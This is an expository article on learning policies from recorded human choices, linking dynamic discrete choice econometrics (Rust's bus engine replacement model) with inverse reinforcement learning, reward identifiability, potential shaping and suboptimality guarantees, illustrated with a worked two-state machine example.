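# Learning policies from recorded human choices over time: what can be guaranteed

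## What is recorded when people choose over time, and what is to be learned from it?

Dynamic discrete choice models describe people who choose repeatedly from a short list of options, where each choice changes the situation they will face next. Economists built the models to infer people's preferences from their choices. Machine learning researchers later took up much the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards a person was pursuing from a record of their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and dates inverse reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell.

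The classic record of choices over time is a bus company's maintenance log. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), the economist John Rust modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the Metropolitan Bus Company in Madison, Wisconsin. In Iskhakov's course notes on the model, each bus comes into the shop once a month, and Zurcher chooses between ordinary maintenance and a new engine. Rust picked this case because it was simple and concrete, though he admitted that few people would take much interest in Zurcher or bus engines as such.

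A log of this sort lists each bus's mileage every month and what the manager did. It does not record what keeping a worn engine for another month cost him in fuel, breakdowns or angry passengers. The task is to find a good replacement policy from the log alone, without seeing those costs or experimenting on the buses. Researchers call this the offline setting because the learner has a fixed record and cannot collect more data.

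Many other records have the same form. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons, physicians choosing treatments and expert drivers in traffic. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and reported that their recommendations scored 16 to 24 percent better on a measure of route quality. Economists usually estimate preferences to predict how people would respond to a new tax or rule, whereas machine learning researchers usually want a policy that does well by those preferences, which is the aim here.

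### States, actions and rewards

Both fields model the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the process is in a state, such as the mileage of a bus, and the person takes one of |A| available actions. The dynamics give the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The reward r(s, a) is the immediate worth of action a in state s, and the log does not record it. The process stops after a horizon of H steps. The sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

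A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s plus the expected value of what follows, which depends on the policy that chooses the later actions. People may care less about later rewards than about present ones. They weight the next step's reward by the discount factor γ (some authors write β), the one after by γ², and so on. Someone with γ = 0 considers only the current reward. Econometric models often let the process run forever, and γ must then be below 1 to keep the sum of weighted rewards finite.

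The learned policy need not discount the future as the person does. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li, Yang and Wang (2023) allow the person any discount factor γ between 0 and 1 but score the learned policy by its undiscounted return. So we can, at least in principle, use a short-sighted manager's recorded choices to find a policy that plans ahead.

An example with a two-state machine is small enough to work through by hand. The machine is either fresh or worn, and the manager decides in each of two periods whether to keep or replace it.

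| State | Action | Reward now | State next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Keep | 1 | Worn |
| Fresh | Replace | 0.2 | Fresh |
| Worn | Keep | 0 | Worn |
| Worn | Replace | 0.2 | Fresh |

Suppose the machine starts out worn. Keeping it twice returns 0. Keeping and then replacing returns 0.2, and replacing twice returns 0.4. The best plan is to replace and then keep, for a return of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2.

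In the first period, the action values differ by more than the rewards do. With the best choices afterwards and no discounting, replacing the worn machine is worth 1.2 and keeping it is worth 0.2 (nothing now, then 0.2 from a replacement in the second period). The action values therefore differ by 1, while the rewards differ by only 0.2, so most of the advantage of replacing a worn machine comes in the next period. A log entry of "worn, replaced" reflects both the manager's tastes and what the manager expected to happen next.

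### What the record can contain

The simplest data are records of how people acted. Li and colleagues assume n trajectories from a single person, with the state and action recorded at each of the H steps. Kang uses a list of triples, each containing a state, an action and the next state. The next states are the learner's only evidence about the dynamics.

A record can also consist of judgements. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study records in which each entry contains two complete trajectories and marks the one a person preferred. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) treats such comparisons as weaker information than a numerical score for each trajectory, since a comparison gives information only about the difference between two returns. Comparisons have an advantage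 over a log of actions because the judge did not have to produce the trajectories, so the record can include courses of action that no sensible manager would have taken. The judge can also respond to features of the whole sequence that don't belong to any single step. Zhan and colleagues allow for this by letting the reward depend on the entire trajectory, which suits written text, where people often rate the finished piece. The best policy may then have to depend on everything that has happened so far.

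The remaining kind of record compares actions within one state. The main example in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) is the training of InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI. The state is a user's prompt, the actions are several candidate replies, and a paid labeller ranks them. In the basic version nothing follows the reply, so H = 1 and there are no dynamics.

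None of these records contains a reward, unlike the logs in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which include a number for how well each step went. In that setting, the learner's only difficulty is that the log is finite and patchy.

### From preferences to choice probabilities

To infer rewards from choices, we need a model of how rewards produce choices. In the last period of the machine problem, the manager faces a single choice with nothing after it. A manager who always took the better action would replace every worn machine. Under that model, a log entry showing a worn machine that was kept would have probability zero, so one such entry is enough to rule the model out, and real logs contain many.

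Random utility models, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed for one-off choices in a paper of 1973, deal with this by adding a private shock ε(a) to the worth of each action. The manager sees the shocks (a spare engine is already on the shelf, say, or a mechanic is off sick) and takes the action with the highest r(s, a) + ε(a). The analyst does not see them and can only give probabilities. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, those probabilities have a simple form:

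P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(r(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions. For a worn machine in the last period, replacing earns 0.2 and keeping earns 0. The probability of replacement is exp(0.2) / (exp(0.2) + exp(0)), or about 55 percent. For a fresh machine, keeping earns 1 against 0.2, and the manager keeps it about 69 percent of the time.

With two options, the formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. Statisticians call this case the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Zhan and colleagues also use it for trajectories, with returns in place of rewards. For rankings, Zhu and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller picks the best reply by the formula above, then the best of those left, and so on.

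The shocks make managers' choices harder to predict, but they help us infer how strongly managers prefer one action to another. If managers never deviated from the better action, their recorded choices could show which action they preferred but not by how much. With shocks, we can estimate the gap from how often they choose each action. For example, 55 replacements in 100 imply a gap of log(55/45), or about 0.2, measured in units of the shocks' spread. If the shocks were ten times as large, the same gap of 0.2 in the original units would produce a replacement rate of only about 50.5 percent.

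Authors disagree about what the shocks represent. Rawat and Rust treat them as things the person knows and the analyst does not, so a surprising choice may be sensible. Li and colleagues describe them in terms of bounded rationality, which makes the same choice look more like a mistake. Both readings give the same probabilities, so the formula cannot be used to tell which is right.

When choices have later consequences, the immediate reward in the formula has to be replaced, and Rust in 1987 replaced it with the action value of a forward-looking person. When people compare actions, the meaning of their labels likewise depends on whether they compare immediate rewards or action values. Zhu and colleagues, in their one-step setting, assume that the labeller compares rewards. Zhan and colleagues, where more steps follow, assume that the labeller compares action values under the best policy.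 For a worn machine in the first period, a labeller comparing immediate rewards would favour replacement 55 percent of the time, and one comparing action values would favour it 73 percent of the time. An analyst who mistook the second labeller's choices for comparisons of immediate reward would estimate the gap in immediate reward at 1 when it is 0.2.

### What counts as a guarantee

The suboptimality of a learned policy is the expected return of the best policy minus its own. If the machine starts out worn, a policy that always keeps it has suboptimality 1.2. A policy that flips a fair coin each period has an expected return of 0.45, so its suboptimality is 0.75.

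A guarantee is an upper bound on this quantity that holds with a stated probability, usually written 1 − δ. The probability concerns the luck of the draw. Another n trajectories from the same manager would have produced a somewhat different log and a somewhat different policy, and for all but a fraction δ of possible logs the bound holds. Zhu and colleagues give a simple example for comparisons of actions in one state, where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If the record covers the good actions well enough, and the method is suitably cautious about the rest, the suboptimality is at most a constant times

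√((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons, but raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent takes only about 30 percent more when d = 10.

The number d represents the richness of the model class, which is the set of reward or value functions the learner considers. Most of these theorems assume that the class contains the true function. A richer class makes this more likely but also offers more ways to fit noise. For classes without a natural d, Li and colleagues use the logarithm of the covering number in the bound. The covering number is how many functions it takes to have one within a small distance of every function in the class. For linear models, its logarithm is roughly d log n, so the bound changes little.

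The horizon H also matters, because errors can accumulate over the steps and longer problems have more reward to lose. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have suboptimality above H, so a bound of 50 for a ten-step problem is true but uninformative. Any bound with large factors is worth checking for this, but the check is often impossible because the constants are conventionally left unspecified.

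Li and colleagues observe that econometricians have mostly studied how the estimated preferences behave as n grows without limit, rather than the error at a given n. They typically prove that the error shrinks like 1/√n and, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution. Standard errors come from results of this kind.

The difference matters even when we estimate a single frequency. Suppose the log has 100 worn machines in their last period and the true replacement rate is 55 percent. By the normal approximation, the observed rate falls within about 10 percentage points of the truth 95 percent of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for every n and every true rate, guarantees only 14 points. The normal approximation gives a tighter bound, but we can't tell from it whether 100 machines are enough for it to be accurate.

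Large-sample results can still answer questions that finite-sample bounds leave open. The InstructGPT developers split each ranking of K replies into K(K − 1)/2 separate pairs before fitting the reward. Zhu and colleagues show that this method and a direct fit to the whole rankings both converge on the true reward, but the direct fit has lower large-sample variance.

All of these results are statistical, and they usually assume that the computer finds the solution the method requires. Zhan and colleagues bound the suboptimality of a policy that exactly solves a worst-case planning problem. They also say that solving this problem is computationally hard in general, and they suggest a more tractable variant for practical use. When action values are linear in known features, however, the first stage of Li and colleagues' method is an ordinary logistic regression, which standard software solves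 reliably. Rawat and Rust warn that, with neural networks, finding a global minimum can be intractable even when a small network would represent the answer well. Randomised training helps to escape poor local solutions but does not remove the worst case. A bound for the exact optimum therefore does not apply to the trained network unless someone also proves that training gets close to that optimum.

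## How do preferences and dynamics together produce a choice?

For a worn machine in its last period, the softmax formula needs only the two immediate rewards. One period earlier, the manager also has to consider what state each action will leave the machine in, and that the next choice will depend on new shocks. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, John Rust worked out how to include both, which produced the dynamic discrete choice model.

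Without shocks, Zurcher's best policy would be to replace every engine above some threshold mileage, but his recorded replacements range from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. The usual remedy was to add an error term to the threshold rule when fitting it to data. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because a person who optimises in the theory then departs from the optimum at random in the statistical model. He instead put the shocks inside the decision problem, so that Zurcher allows for them when he plans.

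### The assumptions

As in one-off choices, taking action a in state s earns r(s, a) + ε(a), and only the person sees the shocks.

The second assumption is conditional independence. The next state depends on the current state and action but not on the current shocks, and once we know the next state, the old shocks don't help predict the new ones. A full workshop this month therefore doesn't help predict whether the workshop will be full next month. Rust admitted that this is a strong assumption, but it simplifies the problem by making the expected value of the future depend only on s and a. We can then define the action value Q(s, a) without including today's shocks. The person takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), which is McFadden's one-off choice problem with Q in place of r.

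Finally, the shocks are independent across actions and follow a Gumbel distribution:

P(ε(a) ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x − c)).

Here c is Euler's constant, about 0.577, which makes the average shock zero. Other distributions are possible, but Rawat and Rust note that the normal distribution, for example, gives no closed-form expressions for the quantities below and requires a lot of computation.

### The softmax rule and the log-sum value

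We can now derive both the choice probabilities and the worth of a state. Let

V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)).

The best available option is worth at most x only if every option is worth at most x. The shocks are independent, so we multiply the probabilities:

P(best ≤ x) = Π_a exp(−exp(Q(s, a) − x − c)) = exp(−exp(V(s) − x − c)).

This is the distribution of a single shock shifted up by V(s). Its mean is V(s), so V(s), called the log-sum value, is what the state is worth on average to someone who will see the shocks before choosing.

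For the choice probabilities, we need the density for action a being worth exactly x while every other action is worth less. Multiplying the density for a by the probabilities for the others gives

exp(Q(s, a)) · exp(−x − c) · exp(−exp(V(s) − x − c)).

The density of the best option is the same expression with exp(V(s)) as the first factor. The two differ by the ratio exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which does not involve x, so integrating over x leaves just that ratio:

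π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)).

This is the softmax rule. Because the ratio is the same at every x, the total worth of the chosen option has the same distribution whichever action is chosen. Its average is V(s). Subtracting the action value Q(s, a) gives the average shock when a is chosen, V(s) − Q(s, a), which equals −log π(a | s). The less likely an action is, the larger the average shock when someone chooses it. In the last period, the manager replaces a fresh machine 31 percent of the time, and the shock in favour of replacement then averages 1.17. When the manager keeps the machine, the shock in favour of keeping averages 0.37.

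### The soft Bellman equation

With the log-sum value as the worth of the next state, the action value becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · log Σ_a′ exp(Q(s′, a′)).

The ordinary Bellman equation uses the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over a′ where this one uses the log-sum. The log-sum always exceeds the maximum, by at most log |A|, and changes smoothly with the action values, hence the name "soft". If the shocks have scale σ, the log-sum becomes σ log Σ exp(Q/σ), which approaches the maximum as σ goes to zero.

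In the machine example, nothing follows the last period, so the action values there are just the rewards. A worn machine has the log-sum value log(exp(0) + exp(0.2)) = 0.798, and a fresh one has log(exp(1) + exp(0.2)) = 1.371. Let γ = 1. For a worn machine in the first period, keeping is worth 0 + 0.798 = 0.798 and replacing is worth 0.2 + 1.371 = 1.571. The gap is 0.773, and the manager replaces the machine with probability

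1 / (1 + exp(−0.773)) = 0.684.

A short-sighted manager with the same rewards would replace it 55.0 percent of the time. If we assumed that the 68.4 percent reflected only immediate rewards, we would infer a reward gap of 0.77 instead of 0.2.

When the manager always chose the best action afterwards, the gap in action values was 1. The gap is smaller here because being able to respond to shocks is worth more when the actions have similar rewards. In the last period, it adds 0.598 to the higher reward available with a worn machine, but only 0.371 with a fresh one, where keeping is usually right anyway.

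### Why there is only one solution

If the process has a last period, we can compute Q directly by working backwards from it. If the process runs forever, Q appears on both sides of the soft Bellman equation, and it isn't obvious that a solution exists or that it is unique.

Kang gives the full proof, which assumes bounded rewards and γ below 1. If two candidate functions Q₁ and Q₂ never differ by more than D, then exp(Q₁) always lies between exp(−D)·exp(Q₂) and exp(D)·exp(Q₂). The same bounds hold for their sums over actions, so the two log-sums differ by at most D. Averaging over next states cannot widen this difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ. So if we put Q₁ and Q₂ into the right-hand side of the equation, the results differ by at most γD.

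If Q₁ and Q₂ were both solutions, applying the right-hand side would leave them unchanged. Their largest difference would then be at most γ times itself, so with γ < 1 it must be zero. To show that a solution exists, we can start from any bounded function and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each change is at most γ times as large as the previous one, so the sequence converges to a solution. Convergence can be slow. At γ = 0.9999, the error bound takes nearly 7,000 rounds to halve.

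The rewards, dynamics and discount factor therefore determine exactly one set of choice probabilities, so we can calculate how likely a given log would be under given preferences. Inferring rewards from choice probabilities is harder.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

Rust had monthly odometer readings and maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. He fitted the model to the 104 newest, which gave him 8,156 bus-months. The state was the mileage since the last new engine, in 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Each month a bus usually stayed in its band or moved up one, and occasionally it moved up two. Replacing the engine returned the bus to the first band. The reward for keeping an engine was minus a running cost that rose with mileage, while replacing it had a fixed cost.

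From choices alone, Rust could estimate these costs only relative to the size of the shocks, but he knew what an engine replacement cost in dollars. For buses bought from 1979 on, the average was $9,499, and the model's estimate was 11.7 shock units. Using this ratio to convert to dollars, he reported that Zurcher behaved as if monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the engine (the printed estimates give $3.91). For the 1975 buses the figure was $1.70. Zurcher had replaced engines in the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average than in the 1975 buses, even though the new engines cost about 25 percent more. According to the model, he did so because he thought the newer buses' running costs rose more than twice as fast.

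These figures assume γ = 0.9999. Rust also fitted a short-sighted Zurcher with γ = 0, who replaces an engine only when this month's savings and shocks justify it. On the same dollar scale, that Zurcher would have to believe that monthly running costs on the newer buses rise by about $126 for every 5,000 miles. A bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, compared with $225 in Rust's forward-looking model. As in the machine example, if we leave out the future benefits of a new engine, we have to exaggerate the present ones to explain why anyone buys it.

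When running costs are assumed to rise linearly, the forward-looking model fits the log better than the short-sighted one. If Zurcher were short-sighted, an advantage this large would occur about 3 percent of the time for the newer buses and 5 percent for the 1975 ones. The figure for all the buses together is less than 0.1 percent, but it assumes that the groups share the same parameters, which Rust's own test rejected. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, re-estimated the model and found a small coding error that had put buses one mileage band too high just after a replacement. Correcting it barely changed these test results.

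I think the choice of cost curve matters more than the coding error.

With a cubic curve instead of a straight line, the short-sighted and forward-looking models fit all the buses about equally well, and with no restriction on the curve they fit identically. So we can't conclude from the log alone that Zurcher looked ahead. We also have to assume that running costs climb less steeply than the short-sighted model requires, which Rust considered obvious. Rust couldn't determine γ either. Values of 0.98 and 0.999999 fitted about as well as 0.9999, because a lower γ and a more expensive engine both delay replacement.

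The two models also predict different replacement rates for old engines. At 450,000 miles, the forward-looking model predicts about 7 percent a month, and the short-sighted one predicts more than 20 percent. There were very few observations beyond 300,000 miles to test these predictions, so Rust asked Zurcher which of several curves best described what he did. Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8 percent.

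Rust used the estimates mainly to predict how many engines the company would buy at other prices. He changed the replacement cost, solved the model again and calculated the expected number of replacements a year. The short-sighted and forward-looking models give about the same number at the actual price, since Rust fitted both to the same log. At other prices, the short-sighted model predicts that purchases respond much more sharply, with more purchases when engines are cheaper and fewer when they are more expensive. Engine prices had hardly varied, so a simple regression of purchases on price could not have produced either demand curve, and the log cannot be used to confirm the forward-looking one.

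Tests of the independence assumption gave mixed results. If the assumption holds, last month's decision should not help to predict this month's once we know the mileage. Rust found no strong evidence against this for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but he found strong evidence against it for the newer ones (p = 0.004). He suspected that the cause was lasting differences between individual buses, which the model would mistake for persistent shocks.

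### The same choices from a taste for randomness

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which grew out of work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, has no private shocks. The person chooses a policy, and at each step receives the reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is the entropy of the choice,

H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s),

which is zero when one action is certain and log |A| when all are equally likely.

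This model leads to the same behaviour as Rust's. Suppose the person in state s can choose any probabilities q(a), and wants to maximise Σ q(a) Q(s, a) + H(q). Let π be the softmax probabilities for these action values and V(s) their log-sum, so that Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s). Substituting this into the objective gives

V(s) − Σ_a q(a) log(q(a) / π(a | s)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and π, which is never negative and is zero only when q = π. The person therefore does best by following the softmax rule, and the state is then worth V(s). This is the same state value as in Rust's model, so the action values satisfy the same soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so the two models give every trajectory the same probability.

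The match requires the weight on entropy to equal the scale of the shocks. It also requires the shocks to average zero, although Kang shows that a nonzero average only adds a constant to the action values and does not change the choices.

The models differ on whether the person randomises. In Rust's model, the state and the shocks fully determine Zurcher's choice, and the entropy term is just the average value of the shocks he acts on. In the maximum-entropy model, the person randomises and likes doing so. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention one possible justification, a 2015 model by Matejka and McKay in which entropy measures the cost of finding out about the options, but it covers only a single choice. We cannot tell the two accounts apart from a record of states and actions alone, but we might with more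 data. If we also knew which service bays were free, Rust's model implies that we should predict Zurcher's choices better, whereas a taste for randomness gives no reason to expect this.

### Are the shocks tastes or mistakes?

Both models count the randomness as a benefit to the person, and both therefore use the log-sum value. Li and colleagues do not. Their person also follows the softmax rule, but values a state by the average of its action values under the person's own policy:

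V̄(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a).

This describes someone who expects to make mistakes. Future shocks will sometimes push this person into a worse action without any compensating benefit. Li and colleagues identify V̄ with what econometricians call the ex-ante value function, but in Rust's model the value before the shocks arrive is the log-sum. They acknowledge that the value function may differ if the noise counts as part of the reward, and say that this adds no complexity to their analysis.

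For given action values, the difference between the two state values is easy to find. The softmax rule says that V(s) = Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) for every action. Averaging over actions gives

V(s) = V̄(s) + H(π(· | s)).

The log-sum value is higher by exactly the entropy of the choice. With two equally good actions, it is 0.69 higher. A person would give up something to have the second action if they regard the shocks as tastes, but not if they regard them as mistakes. Whether a policy without the noise would serve the person better also depends on which reading is right.

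For the last period of the machine example, the values are:

| State | Average of action values | Entropy | Log-sum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | 0.110 | 0.688 | 0.798 |
| Fresh | 0.752 | 0.619 | 1.371 |

Under the mistakes reading, replacing a worn machine in the first period is worth 0.2 + 0.752 = 0.952 and keeping it is worth 0.110. The gap grows from 0.773 to 0.842, which raises the probability of replacement from 0.684 to 0.699. The gap grows because the worn machine has the higher entropy, so its value falls more when the shocks stop counting as a benefit. The effect on behaviour is so small that, even if we knew the rewards, we would need roughly 4,000 recorded choices to tell the two probabilities apart with any confidence.

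The uniqueness proof does not carry over to the average. Suppose one action value is 0 and the other rises from 2.4 to 2.5. The average rises by 0.11, more than the 0.1 increase in the action value, because the person also chooses the better action more often. The log-sum never magnifies a difference this way. With γ close to 1, discounting may not cancel the magnification, so the argument fails for a process that runs forever. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by using a finite horizon, where we can always work backwards from the last step.

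The two readings have a larger effect on the rewards we infer. Suppose we know the action values and the dynamics. The reward is then the action value minus γ times the expected worth of the next state, and since the two readings disagree about that worth, they disagree about the reward:

r_mistakes(s, a) − r_tastes(s, a) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · H(π(· | s′)).

If every action led to the same expected entropy, treating real tastes as mistakes would raise all the inferred rewards in a state equally and leave the gaps between them unchanged. In the machine example, however, keeping leads to an entropy of 0.688 and replacing to 0.619. Suppose the manager's shocks are real tastes, so that the first-period action values differ by 0.773. An analyst who treats them as mistakes will subtract 0.752 − 0.110 = 0.642 for the difference in future value and infer a reward gap of 0.13, about a third less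 than the true 0.2.

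## Can preferences be recovered from choices?

With an unlimited log, we could work out the manager's choice probabilities in every state, and the dynamics, from simple frequencies. We still could not recover the reward, because many different rewards lead to the same choices.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains by counting why choice probabilities alone don't determine rewards. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so they provide only |A| − 1 independent numbers, one fewer than the number of unknown rewards in that state. With 90 mileage bands and two actions, for instance, there are 180 unknown rewards but only 90 independent probabilities.

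This can matter if we want a policy that looks further ahead than the manager did or works under different conditions, but it would not matter if we only wanted to copy the manager.

### Rewards that explain the same choices

Take any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′).

Researchers call this potential shaping, after a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The person receives a bonus Φ(s) for being in state s, but the expected discounted value of that bonus is subtracted from their reward in the step before.

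Kang proves that the choices stay the same by guessing the new action values and checking the guess. Let Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Adding one number to every action value in a state raises the log-sum value by that number, so the next state is now worth V(s′) + Φ(s′). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation becomes

r̃(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = r(s, a) + Φ(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s).

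The guess therefore solves the equation, which has only one solution. The softmax rule depends only on differences between action values in the same state, so Φ(s) cancels and every choice probability stays the same. The same holds if we read the shocks as mistakes, because the average of the action values also rises by Φ(s).

The converse is true too: two rewards that produce the same choices, under the same dynamics and discount factor, can differ only by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it for the maximum-entropy model. The reason is short. By the softmax rule, Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s), and putting this into the Bellman equation gives

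r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

If two rewards lead to the same π, subtracting one from the other cancels the log π terms and leaves a potential shaping term, with Φ equal to the difference between the two state values.

Cao and colleagues also show that V can be any function. For each V, the formula gives a reward under which a person would value the states according to V and make exactly the recorded choices. Setting V to zero everywhere gives r(s, a) = log π(a | s), which describes a person who finds all states equally good and so has no reason to think ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly set V to zero.

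### The units of reward

The formula above assumes shocks of scale 1. With scale σ, its first term becomes σ log π(a | s). If we double both σ and V, every reward doubles and the choices stay the same. So choices can determine rewards only in units of σ, as with Zurcher's running costs.

This is harmless for choosing a policy, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. It does scale the suboptimality, so a guarantee of "at most 0.5" means at most half a shock unit. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) makes a similar distinction for one-off choices, where predicted market shares do not depend on how the analyst fixes the free quantities but welfare levels generally do.

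The shocks must have the same scale in every state. If they were twice as large for worn machines as for fresh ones, an analyst who assumed a constant scale would infer half the true gap in value between replacing and keeping a worn machine.

### Fixing the reward of one action

One number per state is missing, and knowing one reward per state is enough to supply it. Econometricians usually pick a reference action a₀ and assume its reward r(s, a₀) is known in every state, often setting it to zero. By Magnac and Thesmar's theorem, the choice probabilities, the dynamics and the discount factor then determine every action value and every reward. Kang's proof has three steps.

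The first uses log-odds. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule for two actions and subtracting gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) = log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s),

so we know how much better or worse each action is than the reference action.

The second step finds the state values. The softmax rule says that Q(s, a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀ | s), and the Bellman equation says that Q(s, a₀) is the known reward plus the discounted worth of what follows. Setting the two equal gives

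V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′).

This equation is linear in V, its only unknown. When γ is below 1, it has exactly one solution, for the same reason the soft Bellman equation does.

In the last step, we add log π(a | s) to V(s) to get each action value, and then subtract the discounted worth of the next state:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

We can try this on the two-period machine. Suppose the manager's discount factor is 0.5 and we know that replacing always earns 0.2. In the last period, the manager replaces worn machines 55.0 percent of the time and fresh ones 31.0 percent. In the first period, the rate for worn machines is 61.9 percent. The last-period state values are 0.2 − log 0.550 = 0.798 for worn and 0.2 − log 0.310 = 1.371 for fresh. In the first period, the worn state has value 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.371 − log 0.619 = 1.365, and keeping the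 machine has action value 1.365 + log 0.381 = 0.399. Subtracting the discounted future value, 0.5 × 0.798, gives a reward of zero for keeping a worn machine, which is the true reward.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that knowing the average reward in each state under some fixed policy is also enough to recover preferences from choices. Knowing the reward of a reference action is the special case in which the policy always takes that action. A second, smaller record that includes rewards could supply the average.

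Kang gives the bus engines as an example, with replacement as the action of known cost. Rust estimated the replacement cost, but his model assumes it is the same at every mileage, which is nearly as informative as knowing the cost. Replacing an engine always returns the bus to the first mileage band, so any Φ that varied with mileage would make the replacement cost vary too. That leaves only a constant Φ, which raises all rewards equally. The assumption could still be wrong, for instance if a dealer paid less for engines with more miles on them.

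### When the ambiguity changes the policy

If we have no reference action, or the wrong reward for it, we may recover r̃ instead of r. Whether this harms the learned policy depends on how the planner's problem differs from the person's.

If the planner has the same dynamics and the same discount factor, the best policy under r̃ is also the best under r. This is because the extra terms along a trajectory that starts in state s₁ add up to Φ(s₁) on average. The first step subtracts the expected value of γΦ(s₂), and the second step adds Φ(s₂) with weight γ, so these terms cancel in expectation. The later pairs cancel in the same way, provided that Φ is zero once the process has ended. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, Φ(s₁).

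Now let the planner use a different discount factor γ′. The bonus in the second step has weight γ′, but the payment is still γΦ(s₂), because the person's discount factor is built into r̃. On average, the extra terms now add up to

Φ(s₁) + (γ′ − γ) [Φ(s₂) + γ′Φ(s₃) + γ′²Φ(s₄) + …].

The part in square brackets depends on which states the policy visits, so it can change the ranking of policies.

The machine example shows how bad the result can be. The manager has a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the planner does not discount, and Φ is 3 for a worn machine in period 2 and zero otherwise. A worn machine kept in period 1 is still worn in period 2, so the reward for keeping it in period 1 falls by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

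| Period | State | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worn | Keep | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | Worn | Replace | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Worn | Keep | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Worn | Replace | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | Fresh | Keep | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Fresh | Replace | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under both rewards, this manager replaces a worn machine 61.9 percent of the time in period 1 and 55.0 percent in period 2, but the best plan differs. Under the original rewards, replacing in period 1 is worth 1.2 and keeping is worth 0.2, as before. Under the shaped rewards, replacing is still worth 1.2, but keeping is worth −1.5 + 3.2 = 1.7, so a planner who trusted them would keep the worn machine and replace it a period later. If the original rewards are the true ones, that plan has a suboptimality of 1 out of a possible 1.2, and a larger log from the same manager would not reduce it. Any Φ above 2 changes the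 best action in period 1 from replacing to keeping.

A change in the dynamics can cause a similar error even when the discount factors agree. Suppose the planner also uses 0.5, but a new supplier's parts are so poor that a replaced machine is worn again by the next period half the time. Under the true reward, replacing is still better, worth 0.5 against 0.1 for keeping. But the choices are equally consistent with Φ = −3 for a worn machine in period 2. Under that reward, keeping is still worth 0.1, but replacing appears to be worth −0.25. The payments in r̃ were averages under the old dynamics, so they no longer match the bonuses.

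This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result that their shaping leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics. Their shaping reward also depends on the next state, so it adjusts to where the process goes. A reward inferred for state-action pairs has averages over next states under the old dynamics fixed in it.

### Is a reference action only a normalisation?

Kang calls the reference-action assumption "a normalization, not a restriction". This is correct when the aim is only to fit the record. For any choice probabilities and any reference rewards, the three steps produce rewards that fit perfectly, so choices alone can never refute the assumption. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, agree about the fit but add that the assumption can affect what the model predicts for changed conditions.

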